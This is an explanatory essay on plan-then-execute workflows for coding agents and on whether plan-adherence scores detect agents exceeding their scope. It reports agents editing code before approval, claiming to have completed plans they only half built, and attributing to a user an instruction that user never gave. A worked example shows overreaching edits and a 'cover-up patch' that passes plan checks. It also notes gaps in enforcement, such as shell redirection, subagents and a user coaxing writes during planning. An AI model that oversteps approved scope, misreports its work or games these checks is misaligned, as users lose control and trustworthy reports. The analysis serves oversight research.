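# Agent-declared plans as a standard for judging whether an agent stayed in scope

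## How agents plan first and act after approval

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action. A coding agent works this way inside a software project, and it may run many commands and change several files for a single request before it reports back to the user.

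Many coding agents can write a plan before they change anything. In this workflow, called plan-then-execute, the agent studies the project, writes down the changes it intends to make, and waits. The user accepts the plan or sends it back, and the agent edits the project only after the user accepts. The accepted list of intended changes is the approved plan. GitHub (2026) announced a plan mode for Copilot CLI, its terminal coding agent, in January 2026. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced one for Google's terminal agent that March.

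A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent writes code based on it. It also records what the user accepted, so anyone can later compare the work with the plan to judge whether the agent went too far. It is still unclear how often this comparison gives the right answer, or what agents would learn if developers rewarded them for passing it.

### From request to finished change

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user enters plan mode with a keystroke or by putting "/plan" in front of a request. According to Anthropic, Claude first reads files and runs shell commands to explore, then writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* describes the exploration phase of Copilot's Plan agent in more detail. Before proposing anything, the agent uses read-only tools to list the files in the workspace, read the ones relevant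 to the request, and read a file of standing instructions if the project has one.

Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, inspected the product's prompts and found that a plan was a markdown file (plain text with light formatting) with no further structure. Under the prompt, the model had to include only its recommended approach, give the paths of the critical files it would modify, and keep the plan short enough to scan quickly. An agent that follows these instructions will leave things out on purpose, so a minor file or a routine command may be missing from the plan even though nobody meant to forbid it.

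Claude then presents the plan and asks how to proceed. The user can approve it and let the agent work in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most permission prompts, or approve it and review each edit. The user can also keep planning and tell Claude what to change. A shortcut opens the plan in a text editor, so the user may have written part of the text the agent finally works from. Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing. In the version Ronacher examined, the agent then read the plan file back from disk and worked from it.

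Reviewing the finished work is the last step, and it is a separate decision from approving the plan. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, describes a checkpoint for each. Before any edits, the user reads the approach, the files it will touch and the tradeoffs, and decides whether this is the right change to make. Before accepting the work, the user reads the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed) and the evidence, which the user should have specified at the first checkpoint. According to the slides, people tend to skip the second decision and accept a result because they liked the plan.

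### The plan-first pull request

A team can follow the same sequence on GitHub, where developers store and review code, using a pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, where people can discuss the changes and automatic checks can run. Microsoft's *Separate planning, reasoning, and execution* describes a plan-first version in which the agent opens a pull request containing only a plan. Reviewers discuss, refine and approve the plan there. The agent then implements it in follow-up commits (saved sets of changes) or in a new pull request.

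An agent can instead put the plan and the first code changes into one pull request from the start. GitHub still blocks the merge until the required reviews and checks are complete, so the two approaches differ in when a human first reviews the agent's work. Microsoft recommends approving the plan first for work that is risky or hard to reverse, such as changes to production systems or authentication, and combining the two where speed matters more and a mistake is easy to undo. It argues that reviewers who see only the final diff have lost the chance to check intent early and to control scope before the change has any effect.

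When an agent implements its plan in follow-up commits to a pull request, the plan and the changes appear on the same page, where several people can compare them. In December 2025, Claude Code kept its plan file in one of its own folders. Ronacher, who prefers to keep such a file where he can edit it, considered this a drawback.

### What software enforces before approval

Whether the agent waits for approval depends on the harness, the program between the model and the computer. The model only chooses the next step. The harness checks that step against its policy and runs the tool, and according to UT Austin, nothing changes on disk until the tool runs. A vendor can therefore write "do not edit" into the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply, or program the harness to refuse edits. Microsoft tells teams to treat such instructions as guidance and to count only tool allowlists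 (lists of the tools an agent may use) and gates as enforcement.

According to Anthropic's current description, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that switches off permission prompts and safety checks. Some developers habitually grant every permission, as Ronacher had done since he started using Claude. During planning, a second model, the classifier, reviews shell commands by default. If auto mode is unavailable or the user has turned this review off, Claude Code instead prompts the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only set.

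Ronacher, by contrast, found that the file-writing tools remained available in plan mode in December 2025, and that Claude used the ordinary edit tool to write the plan file. He had expected the tools themselves to become read-only, but as far as he could tell, there was no enforcement beyond the prompt, which repeatedly reminded the model that it was in read-only mode. Either Anthropic added the block later or he missed a check outside the parts he read. Either way, the label "plan mode" doesn't show whether an agent is blocked from writing files or only told not to.

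A real block can also have gaps. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a harness that rejects all edits made with edit tools, except those to the plan file, until the user approves the plan, even if the user has turned on automatic approval. But the block doesn't cover the shell, so a command that redirects its output into a file can still write to the project. It also doesn't cover subagents, the helper agents that a main agent launches for part of a task. Google's version restricts Gemini CLI to a subset of its tools and, according to Kipruto and colleagues, lets it modify only some of its own files.

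Agents sometimes make changes before the user has approved a plan. In February 2026 or soon after, a user of the code editor Cursor reported, in a forum thread titled *Plan mode triggers code changes*, that the agent had changed code when asked to revise a plan. A reply on behalf of Cursor's team called this a known issue seen across different models and setups, and a later reply conceded that plan mode did not reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations. The suggested remedies were to start a fresh chat and to word the request more clearly. Both help a model follow an instruction, which suggests that plan mode relied mostly on an instruction to prevent edits. Carlos, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, reported the same fault with a different model on a March 2026 build and got much the same answer.

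Other reports concern the approval step. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a reply confirmed a bug in which the agent went straight to implementation. The user had also seen the agent attribute to them an instruction to implement the plan, which they had never written. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, the user said "let's use it" to mean that the plan should adopt an idea, but the agent took the phrase as permission to start. Replies in these threads confirm several of the faults, but there is no data on how often they occur. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt, after persuading the agent to write files during planning, asked for write permissions that the system enforces regardless of what the model decides. A reply said that plan mode would now edit only markdown files. The harness enforces this rule, which would stop most of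 the edits that users had complained about.

### What holds the agent to the plan afterwards

When the user approves a plan in Claude Code, the session switches to a different permission mode, which changes what the software enforces. Anthropic describes no step at which the software compares later edits with the plan. The agent has the plan in its context and will usually follow it, but that depends on the model.

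In Claude Code's auto permission mode, a classifier reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or target infrastructure it does not recognise. Its default block list includes production deploys, force pushes (which overwrite shared history) and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The classifier checks actions against the request and this list, not against the agent's plan. It also never receives most edits, because Claude Code automatically approves file edits in the working directory, except in protected paths, and sends only what remains to the classifier.

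Because of that order, the classifier enforces only some of the limits that users state in conversation. If a user says "don't push", it blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But edits in the working directory do not reach the classifier, so if a user says "leave the payment code alone", only the model's own compliance would protect that code. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic points users to deny rules, which block in every mode but only protect files the user thought of beforehand.

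The other approval option, reviewing each edit, puts a person in front of every change but loses most of the time the agent saves. A training course from Anthropic describes a general shift from watching edits happen to reviewing finished artifacts after longer autonomous sessions. Pull requests already work this way. Code goes through required checks and designated reviewers before it is merged, but the automatic checks test the code, so a reviewer has to notice when the diff includes a file that was never in the plan.

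### Deviation and overreach

If nobody watches the edits, someone or something has to judge the record afterwards. This record of the agent's actions and the results it saw is called a trajectory, and the program, model or person that scores it is called a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it towards the behaviour that scored well. The score used in this training is called the reward.

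A developer who wants agents to stay within bounds needs a grader that can tell when an agent has left them. The bounds are the scope, the set of actions that the user has allowed, expressly or by implication. Call the set of actions in a trajectory T, the set that the approved plan permits P, and the scope S. Then:

- deviation by addition = T − P, what the agent did minus what the plan permits;
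- overreach = T − S, what the agent did minus what the user allows.

A deviation is any difference between the approved plan and what the agent did, including steps the agent added, omitted, replaced or moved. Additions matter most here because overreach means acting outside the scope, which an agent does not do by leaving out a step.

The grader should measure overreach, but nobody has written down everything the user would allow. Good practice even discourages users from trying. UT Austin advises them to state the outcome they want, add any constraints the agent can't learn from the repository, and leave the individual steps to the agent. In its example request, the user asks for a fix to a crash on empty searches, says that other searches must behave as before, and tells the agent to ask before changing the program's command-line interface. The user doesn't mention any files. The user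 would have views on hundreds of possible actions if asked, but has expressed only three or four, so a grader that scores overreach directly has to guess the rest.

The written plan lists steps and often file paths, which a program can match against the paths in the diff. The user has seen the plan, and it is specific to the task, unlike a general list of dangerous commands. This makes it tempting to use T − P in place of T − S, and a developer can turn T − P into a plan-adherence score, which measures how closely execution matched the plan.

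Using the plan as a stand-in for what the user would allow can produce two kinds of error. An action in T and S but outside P raises a false alarm, because the user would allow it but the plan does not. An action in T and P but outside S goes undetected, because the plan permits it but the user would not. The two measures agree on a given run if P and S agree about the actions the agent took, even if they differ about others. A plan can therefore work well as a standard while an agent behaves in familiar ways, but fail when the agent starts doing other things, as it may after further training.

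### Six runs of one task

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to fix wrong dates in an invoice export. The agent explores the project and proposes a plan to read the export code, write a test that fails because of the wrong dates, edit export/dates.py, and run the test. The user approves the plan. The table shows six ways the work might go. For now, only the steps listed in the plan count as permitted.

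| Run | What the agent does | Added to the plan | Outside the scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Follows the plan | Nothing | No |
| B | Writes the test only after the edit | Nothing; the order differs | No |
| C | Follows the plan and also runs the existing test suite | One test run | Almost certainly not |
| D | Follows the plan and also rewrites export/money.py | One edit | Yes |
| E | Finds the fault in shared/timezone.py and edits that file without asking | One edit, in place of the planned one | Open to dispute |
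| F | Finds the same fault, stops, and edits only after the user approves the change | Nothing, once the plan includes the change | No |

Run B is worse work than run A. A test that fails before the edit and passes after it shows that the edit fixed the bug, while a test written afterwards might have passed without the edit. The user has lost evidence the agent promised in its plan. But the agent did nothing the user had not allowed, so a grader that marks run B down is measuring diligence and should not report the result as overreach.

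Runs C and D each add one action, so a simple count of additions gives them the same score. But the addition in run C leaves the source code unchanged, and most developers would welcome it. Run D rewrites code that, judging by its name, handles the amounts on customers' invoices, which a request about dates doesn't cover. If both files are in the working directory and outside the protected paths, Claude Code in auto mode would allow the edits in runs D and E without consulting the classifier. If the user had to approve edits individually, they would see a prompt for each of these edits and for the one listed in the plan.

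Run F contains an amendment, a change to the plan that the agent proposes mid-task and the user approves before the agent carries it out. A grader with only the original plan will see the same unplanned edit in runs E and F, so it also needs the amendment. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the prompt explicitly relies on it doing so. An agent in that mode that discovers the fault in shared/timezone.py is therefore somewhat more likely to proceed without asking, as in run E.

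Run E is the hard case. The agent's edit to shared/timezone.py was arguably part of the job, because the user asked for correct dates and the fault could be fixed at its source only in that file. But the user had approved a change to one export module, and other parts of the program presumably rely on a file in a folder named "shared". The user might well have wanted to hear about a change to every date in the system before the agent made it. The two views agree on what the agent did but differ over what the user's approval of the plan bound it to do.

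## Three views of what an approved plan binds the agent to

Whether the agent in run E overreached depends on what the approved plan bound it to. On the contract view, the agent may do only what the plan lists. On the forecast view, the plan only predicts how the work will go, and the user's request sets the limits. On the amendment view, the plan binds the agent, but both sides expect to revise it, so the agent may go beyond it once the user has agreed.

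Each view gives a different formula for overreach. As before, T is the set of actions the agent took, P the set the approved plan permits, and S the scope. The set I contains actions too ordinary to list, such as running the existing tests, and M contains actions the user approved mid-task before the agent took them. The symbol ∪ denotes the union of sets.

| View | What the agent may do | Overreach |
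| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | P | T − P |
| Forecast | S, judged from the request and the effects | T − S |
| Amendment | P ∪ I ∪ M | T − (P ∪ I ∪ M) |

### The plan as a contract

An approved plan puts in writing a boundary that existed only in the user's head, and both sides accept it before the work begins. The agent drafts the plan, so the user doesn't have to think of every action in advance. A reviewer who took no part in the conversation can check the work against the plan, and a second reviewer should usually reach the same answer.

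*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that reason and act through code, describes planning as contract formation. The agent works in a loop of planning, execution and verification. During execution, the harness runs the work in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and controls which state changes it permits. During verification, it uses deterministic sensors, which are checks that always give the same result on the same input. Both stages can check the work against the plan agreed at the start.

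The survey also gives a reason not to take the contract idea too far. Fu and colleagues exclude human intent from what they count as code. They argue that software can record parts of an intention in a form that a machine can check, but that the record should not be confused with the intention itself. An approved plan is such a record. Holders of the contract view know that the plan will sometimes differ from what the user wanted, and they accept those errors in exchange for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone guessing the user's intent.

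DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, concludes that a plan binds an agent only if something enforces it. The lab published a developer's account of working with Cline, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent would say it was going to build a program's backend and frontend, build only half, and then claim to have followed its plan. Popular add-ons that made the agent plan first didn't fix this, because they only gave the agent more text that it could ignore. DAPLab recommends putting a stepwise plan in a separate file and requiring the agent to review, test and tick off each step before it starts the next.

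This is one developer's experience with one tool, and the main complaint is about omissions, not overreach. Some of the other complaints concern additions, such as rearranged folders and overbuilt components, but the developer attributes those to ignored conventions rather than a broken plan. The remedy also leaves the agent to check off its own steps. This may well help an agent that loses track of its work, but an agent that already claims to have finished steps it skipped could check those off too.

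In a firmer version, someone else does the checking. In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, the engineer revises the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. The engineer then commits the approved plan to the repository as plan.md, and a later review checks the diff against it. The sample plan, for a page that shows customers the status of their claims, names three files, gives the order of work, records one risk and lists the tests that will prove the result. A reviewer would have to guess much less with this plan than with the quickly scannable kind that Ronacher found Claude Code's prompt calls for.

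Anthropic suggests that teams track how often the merged diff still matches the committed plan. It lists this alongside the number of rework cycles as a sign of how well the process is working, not as a test for overreach. The measure would be a poor test for overreach without further records, because Anthropic tells engineers in the same lesson to update plan.md in the same commit whenever the work departs from it. If the agent in run E had edited shared/timezone.py and added the file to plan.md in one commit, the final diff would match the final plan as well as it does in run F. The two runs would still differ in who accepted the revision and when, so a grader would need the log that Anthropic says teams keep of the plan's revisions and who accepted them.

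On the contract view, run D is a breach because the plan doesn't list export/money.py. Run E is a breach for the same reason, even if the edit correctly fixed the dates, and the agent could have asked the user first. Run F complies, since the user accepted a revised plan before the agent acted on it. Run C's extra test run is technically a breach too, although a team can prevent this by adding a standing clause that lets the agent run tests.

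This strictness is attractive because it lets the user rely on the plan. Seeing that a plan leaves the shared code alone is useful only if the agent will in fact leave it alone. If the agent may depart from the plan whenever that seems sensible, the user has to read the whole diff with as much suspicion as if there were no plan.

### The plan as a forecast

The contract view also allows some bad work. Suppose the agent finds the fault in shared/timezone.py, notes that the plan names only export/dates.py, and adds a correction there that cancels the error. The test passes and the diff matches the plan. But every other part of the program that uses the shared file still gets wrong dates, and whoever fixes that file will break the invoices again. A grader that scores only plan adherence would rate this cover-up patch above run E.

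Holders of the forecast view say this happens when people treat a prediction as a promise. The agent writes its plan after reading some files but before it has changed anything or seen a test fail, so it knows less about the problem than it will at any later point. If developers penalise every departure, they reward the agent for standing by its early mistakes. DAPLab's account also supports this worry. One fault it lists is that agents fix the symptom closest to the error and leave the cause alone, and a plan that names the wrong file pushes an agent towards doing that.

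The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known theoretical argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She argued that people use a plan as a resource when they act, but that it does not determine what they do. Her example is a canoeist about to go through rapids, who may plan a route between the rocks but, once in the current, will respond to the water with whatever skill they have. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

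Suchman based her argument on a study at Xerox of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it chose its next instruction by working out how far the user had got. It could detect only a few things, such as a button press, and not the users' discussion of what they thought was going on. Sometimes the users had misunderstood the task but their actions happened to fit the plan, so the system carried on and nobody noticed the mistake until later. Similarly, a grader that compares file paths with a plan would not flag the cover-up patch, because the edit is in the right file.

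Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, has made a related objection to spec-driven development, in which people write a full specification before a coding agent starts work. He says this assumes nobody will learn anything during implementation that would change the specification. UT Austin similarly advises users to state the outcome and leave the individual steps to the agent, although its slides also tell them to review a plan.

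On this view, a grader should ignore the plan and ask whether each change served the request, what else it affected, and whether it was easy to undo. Run D is overreach because the request doesn't cover the extra edit, and it would still be overreach if the agent had included export/money.py in the plan and the user had missed it. Under the contract view, listing the file in the plan would make the edit permitted.

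The verdict on run E depends on the consequences of the edit. If it only corrected wrong dates, the agent did what the user had asked. But another team might have written code that compensates for the old error, which the edit would break. An agent that made the edit without looking for such code took a risk with other people's work, and someone who holds the forecast view can call that overreach without mentioning the plan. Run F is within the scope too. The pause was worthwhile if the edit might have done damage, and otherwise it only made the user wait.

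Suchman was explaining how people act, so her argument doesn't settle what approval commits an agent to. A plan can create an obligation even if it doesn't determine what someone does. People make promises partly so that others know what they can count on if circumstances change. If a builder has agreed to leave a wall standing and learns mid-job that the house would be better without it, the builder has a good reason to phone the owner, but not to knock the wall down.

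In practice, the forecast view also requires a grader to guess from a short request what the user would have allowed, and approved plans were supposed to replace that guess. It lets the agent decide during the task whether its own departure from the plan is harmless, and an agent trying to finish the task has a reason to judge that it is.

### The plan as a contract that can be amended

The amendment view still treats the plan as binding but doesn't assume that its text is complete. The theory behind it comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compare the reward that a designer writes for an AI system with the contract that an employer writes for a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are never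 complete, because people fail to foresee some situations, find others too costly to write down, and care about some things that no court could verify.

Employment contracts work despite their gaps because much of the agreement lies outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the familiar example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk round it, knowing that law and custom fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to draw on the same outside norms.

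Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about rewards, but their argument also applies to approved plans. Some gaps in a plan are easy to fill. Everyone expects a developer to run the existing tests, so run C needs no amendment. The gap in run E is harder, because a reasonable user might want the shared file fixed at once, fixed later by the team that owns it, or left alone until after a release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasize agents that can read unwritten norms. Under the amendment view, the agent should also ask when those norms don't settle the question. Asking is easier for an agent in the middle of a task than for the parties to many contracts, because the agent can often message the user.

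*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) shows how a written standard can allow an agent to ask questions. Song, an independent researcher, adapts Design by Contract, a method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. An agent can reach a good result in many ways, so Song's "behavior contract" specifies which results are acceptable without fixing the sequence of steps. It has five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G), which are applied to the invoice task in the right-hand column of this table.

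| Part | What it contains | In the invoice task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C, context and preconditions | The caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent must have | The user may change this project; a test reproduces the wrong dates |
| I, input domain | The request, event or delegated task that starts the work | "Fix the wrong dates in the invoice export" |
| A, acceptable outcomes | A class of valid resolutions, qualified abstentions and escalations, any of which satisfies the contract | Correct dates, or a report that the fault is in a shared file and a request for a decision |
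| V, verdict | A procedure for grading the trajectory, with fixed checks by a program and a rubric applied by a model | A program checks the tests and the changed files; a model judges whether the changes serve the request |
| G, operating envelope | Limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, plus absolute prohibitions | A time limit; no deployment to production |

A trajectory satisfies the contract if the preconditions hold, both kinds of check pass, and the agent stays within every limit. A grader that can't reach a conclusion returns "indeterminate". Song counts that result as a failure under safety and abstention rules, so an agent fails a safety rule if the record doesn't show whether it crossed the limit. For quality rules, Song leaves the result out of the calculation and reports it separately.

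Part A matters most here. When the agent in run F has found the fault and stopped, a grader that counts completed steps records two omissions, because the agent has not edited export/dates.py or run the final test. Under Song's definition, the agent has already reached an acceptable outcome, because it put the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

Song distinguishes three ways an agent can stop. It abstains when evidence is missing or contradictory, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and clarifies when the request is ambiguous. The agent in run F has the evidence and understands the request, so its stop is an escalation. Song's template lists "high-blast-radius" changes, which could affect many other things, as a reason to escalate, and an edit to a shared time-zone file may well be one.

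On the amendment view, runs D and E are both breaches, but run E is a breach for a different reason than on the contract view. The agent decided alone something it should have put to the user. If it had edited an unlisted file that only the new test used, the edit would still be a breach on the contract view but not on the amendment view. In run F, the agent does what the amendment view requires. The cover-up patch is wrong on this view because an agent that learns its plan rests on a mistake should say so, even if it can carry out every step.

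An agent could abuse this standard by asking about everything. Song anticipates this and suggests that teams monitor the rate of avoidable abstentions alongside the rate of prohibited actions. But it takes judgement to decide which abstentions were avoidable and which gaps were important enough to raise, so the amendment view brings back some of the guesswork that the contract view had removed.

Song's contract also differs from an approved plan, which the agent writes itself for one task. People write the contract before deployment to cover many runs, the business owner approves the intended behaviour, and changes come as new versions. Song's paper is a proposal with two illustrative case studies, and Song states that neither is a controlled experiment. The paper shows that a team can define escalation as success, but it doesn't establish that agents graded this way overreach less.

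### What OpenAI asks of its own models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, borrows from all three views. *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a later version, called for the user and the model to agree on a scope that covered which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for approval. The model had to stay strictly within that scope, even if an action outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. If it couldn't finish within the scope, or if a broader one would give much better results, it had to tell the user and ask.

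That is close to the amendment view, but in the 2025 version OpenAI suggested recording the agreed scope as a set of fields rather than a list of steps. The fields cover allowed tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, constraints on the tools and additional details in free text. In one example, the user asks for a business trip to London. The model proposes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and the use of a saved travel account, and leaves open which hotel it will book. An agent can change its plan many times within limits like these without leaving its scope.

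OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision keeps the strict limit. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), the model must still propose the $4,000 budget and the 24-hour deadline for the London trip, and it must not cross those limits even for the user's benefit.

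Clubic reports two more examples in which the user's permission seems broad enough to cover the action. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In the other, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, yet the model must stop in a case that involves the bank details. P seems to permit inventing the death and paying the invoice, but S does not, and a plan-based grader misses this kind of overreach.

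The new version also changes the rule on side effects, which had been at root level, so neither developers nor users could override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports from the change log that the rule is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users can explicitly override principles at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change but also relayed an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. A grader may therefore have to treat the same side effect as overreach for one user and acceptable for another who has expressly waived the default.

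Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found a new note against getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not edit a file therefore may not have a subagent edit it either, which matters for harnesses like xAI's, where the block on edits doesn't cover subagents. He also quotes a passage saying that OpenAI wants its models to consider what a user would decide on reflection, but not to treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". The agent in run E may have been right that the user would want the shared file fixed, but under this principle that didn't give it permission to fix it.

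The Model Spec still doesn't fully decide run E, because the agreed scope and the approved plan may not be the same. If the user had agreed to date fixes anywhere in the project, the edit to shared/timezone.py was within scope, and only the guidance on side effects would count against it. If the plan's list of files was the agreed limit, the edit was outside. In another example from the 2025 version, the product's design set the scope. The user had switched on automatic code changes and asked the model to fix a memory leak, and it went ahead. Claude Code's plan approval looks more like a negotiated scope, but a list of files in a plan doesn't show whether the user read it as a limit or as background. The Model Spec also describes an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect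 the document.

### Where the views part

Run D is unacceptable and run F is acceptable under all three views. The views differ on run E and the cover-up patch because of four underlying disagreements about how agents, users and graders behave. Evidence can narrow each disagreement.

One disagreement is over what plan-adherence scores measure. The contract view works only if a low score means that the agent went too far. If most departures from the plan are skipped tests and reordered steps, the score mainly measures diligence, and an average can hide the few departures that matter. Song describes a hypothetical release that raises an agent's accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes it 4% worse at respecting a compliance boundary, for example by making an unauthorised change. Someone judging by a single combined score would approve that release.

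Vague plans are a problem mainly for the two views that treat the plan as binding. If the plan had said "fix the date handling", run E would have been in scope on the contract view, and the agent in run F would have had no obvious reason to stop. The agent writes the first draft, so it could loosen its own limits by choosing broader words. On the forecast view, a vague plan gives the grader less evidence but gives the agent no extra permission.

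The views also depend on approval in different ways. For a plan to bind as a contract, the user must have understood and accepted its limits, and an amendment means little if the user clicks "yes" without reading it. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that asking for too many confirmations could train users to confirm everything. If that happens often, run F offers less protection than it seems to. This is less of a problem for the forecast view, which treats approval as one piece of evidence about what the user wanted.

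Finally, someone has to tell justified changes from unjustified ones. The forecast view depends entirely on this judgement, because it has no other test for run E. The amendment view requires it only for identifying the gaps that an agent should have raised with the user. Holders of the contract view try to avoid it by treating every unapproved addition alike. If graders are good at recognising justified changes, that strictness prevents a lot of useful work for little benefit. The strict rule may be safer, even though it allows the cover-up patch, if graders are easily fooled by an agent's explanation for departing from the plan.

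## Whether plan-adherence scores measure scope

The contract view treats every unapproved addition to the plan as overreach. A developer who holds this view might score how closely an agent followed its plan and take a low score as a sign of overreach. Researchers have built several plan-adherence scores, mostly to explain why agents fail at tasks. Before using one to judge scope, the developer needs to know which departures from the plan lower the score, and by how much.

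The scores described here mainly detect planned steps that the agent skipped or took out of order. Whether the agent overreached depends on which steps it added and which files, accounts or servers they affected. An agent can therefore exceed its scope and still get a perfect adherence score.

### Scoring the phases of the work

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The standard instructions gave the agent a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the application code, and validate the patch with tests. A program assigned each action to a phase. It counted reading files as navigation and any edit to application code as patching. Writing or running a new test counted as reproduction before the first such edit and as validation afterwards. Running the project's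 existing tests fell outside the plan.

The overall score combines three measures. Let K be the set of phases in the plan and L the set of phases in the trajectory. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

- Phase compliance = |K ∩ L| / |K|. This is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order compliance = q / |K|, where q is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order.
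- Phase fidelity = |K| / |K ∪ L|. This falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't name.
- Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3), the geometric mean of the other three.

One agent in the study spent its first four steps on a reproduction test before reading the code. Three of its four phases first appeared in the planned order, so its order compliance was 3/4. Another agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it untested, which gave it a phase compliance of 1/2.

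The invoice plan from earlier has the same four phases, with export/dates.py as the file to patch. Applying the formulas to the six runs gives these scores.

| Run | What the agent does | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Plan compliance | Outside the scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Follows the plan | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| B | Writes the test after the edit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 | No |
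| C | Also runs the existing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 | Almost certainly not |
| D | Also rewrites export/money.py | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| E | Edits shared/timezone.py without asking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Open to dispute |
| F | Edits shared/timezone.py after the user approves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

In run B, the new test comes after the edit, so the program labels it as validation and finds no reproduction phase. That lowers two of the three measures. In run C, the existing tests add a fifth kind of work to a plan with four, so phase fidelity is 4/5. Run D contains an extra edit to the code that handles invoice amounts, but the program labels any edit to application code as patching, which is in the plan.

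Run D, the clear case of overreach, therefore scores the same as the perfect run and higher than two harmless ones. A developer who investigated every score below 0.95 would look into runs B and C and pass run D. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that flagged run D would flag all six runs.

Run F scores lower if the grader evaluates it when the agent stops to ask. With two of the four phases done, phase compliance and order compliance are both 1/2, and the overall score is 0.63. The agent that submitted an untested patch would get the same score if it did nothing else outside the plan.

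The standard plan had to suit hundreds of different bugs, so it couldn't name files. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by phase may omit project-specific details. A developer with a more specific plan could treat "edit export/dates.py" as its own phase and an edit to any other file as unplanned. Run D would then score 0.93, but so would run C, because each adds one kind of unplanned work. Run E would fall to 0.77 because it also lacks the planned edit. The formula would still not distinguish the welcome test run in C from the unwanted rewrite in D, and it would rate the disputed edit in E below D's clear overreach.

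The formula also gives omissions more weight than additions. Leaving out one of four phases lowers both phase compliance and order compliance, while an unplanned kind of work lowers only phase fidelity. Phase fidelity counts kinds of work, so the number of unplanned actions of the same kind doesn't affect the score. Under the finer labels, rewriting twenty unlisted files would lower the score no more than rewriting one.

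When Liu and colleagues added the existing tests to the plan, phase fidelity rose to 1.00 for all four models, whether or not they fixed the bug. So nearly everything it had penalised under the standard plan was probably a harmless addition like the one in run C. The study can't show how many agents also edited code they should have left alone, because those edits counted as patching.

### Matching the declared steps

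In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan for each task before acting. They then compared the plan with the trajectory, using a rule-based program and, separately, a language model as a judge.

The program drops any text in the plan that doesn't call for an action, then checks whether each remaining step matches something the agent did. It compares both the intention and the target, so taking a mug is a different step from taking a plate. The trajectory passes if every step matches in the declared order, even if the agent did other things in between. In one household task, the agent planned to take a mug from a countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before it took the mug, and the rule allows the extra visit.

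This makes sense for an agent that has to search for a mug, but it also means run D passes along with run C. Run B fails because its test comes too late. Run E probably fails too, but only because the agent never made the planned edit to export/dates.py. If the agent had also made a trivial change to that file, the program could have matched every step, and the unapproved edit to shared/timezone.py wouldn't have counted against it.

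People also disagree about whether an agent has kept to its plan. Oota and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 100 trajectories from household tasks. The annotators agreed on 71%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each about as well as they agreed with each other.

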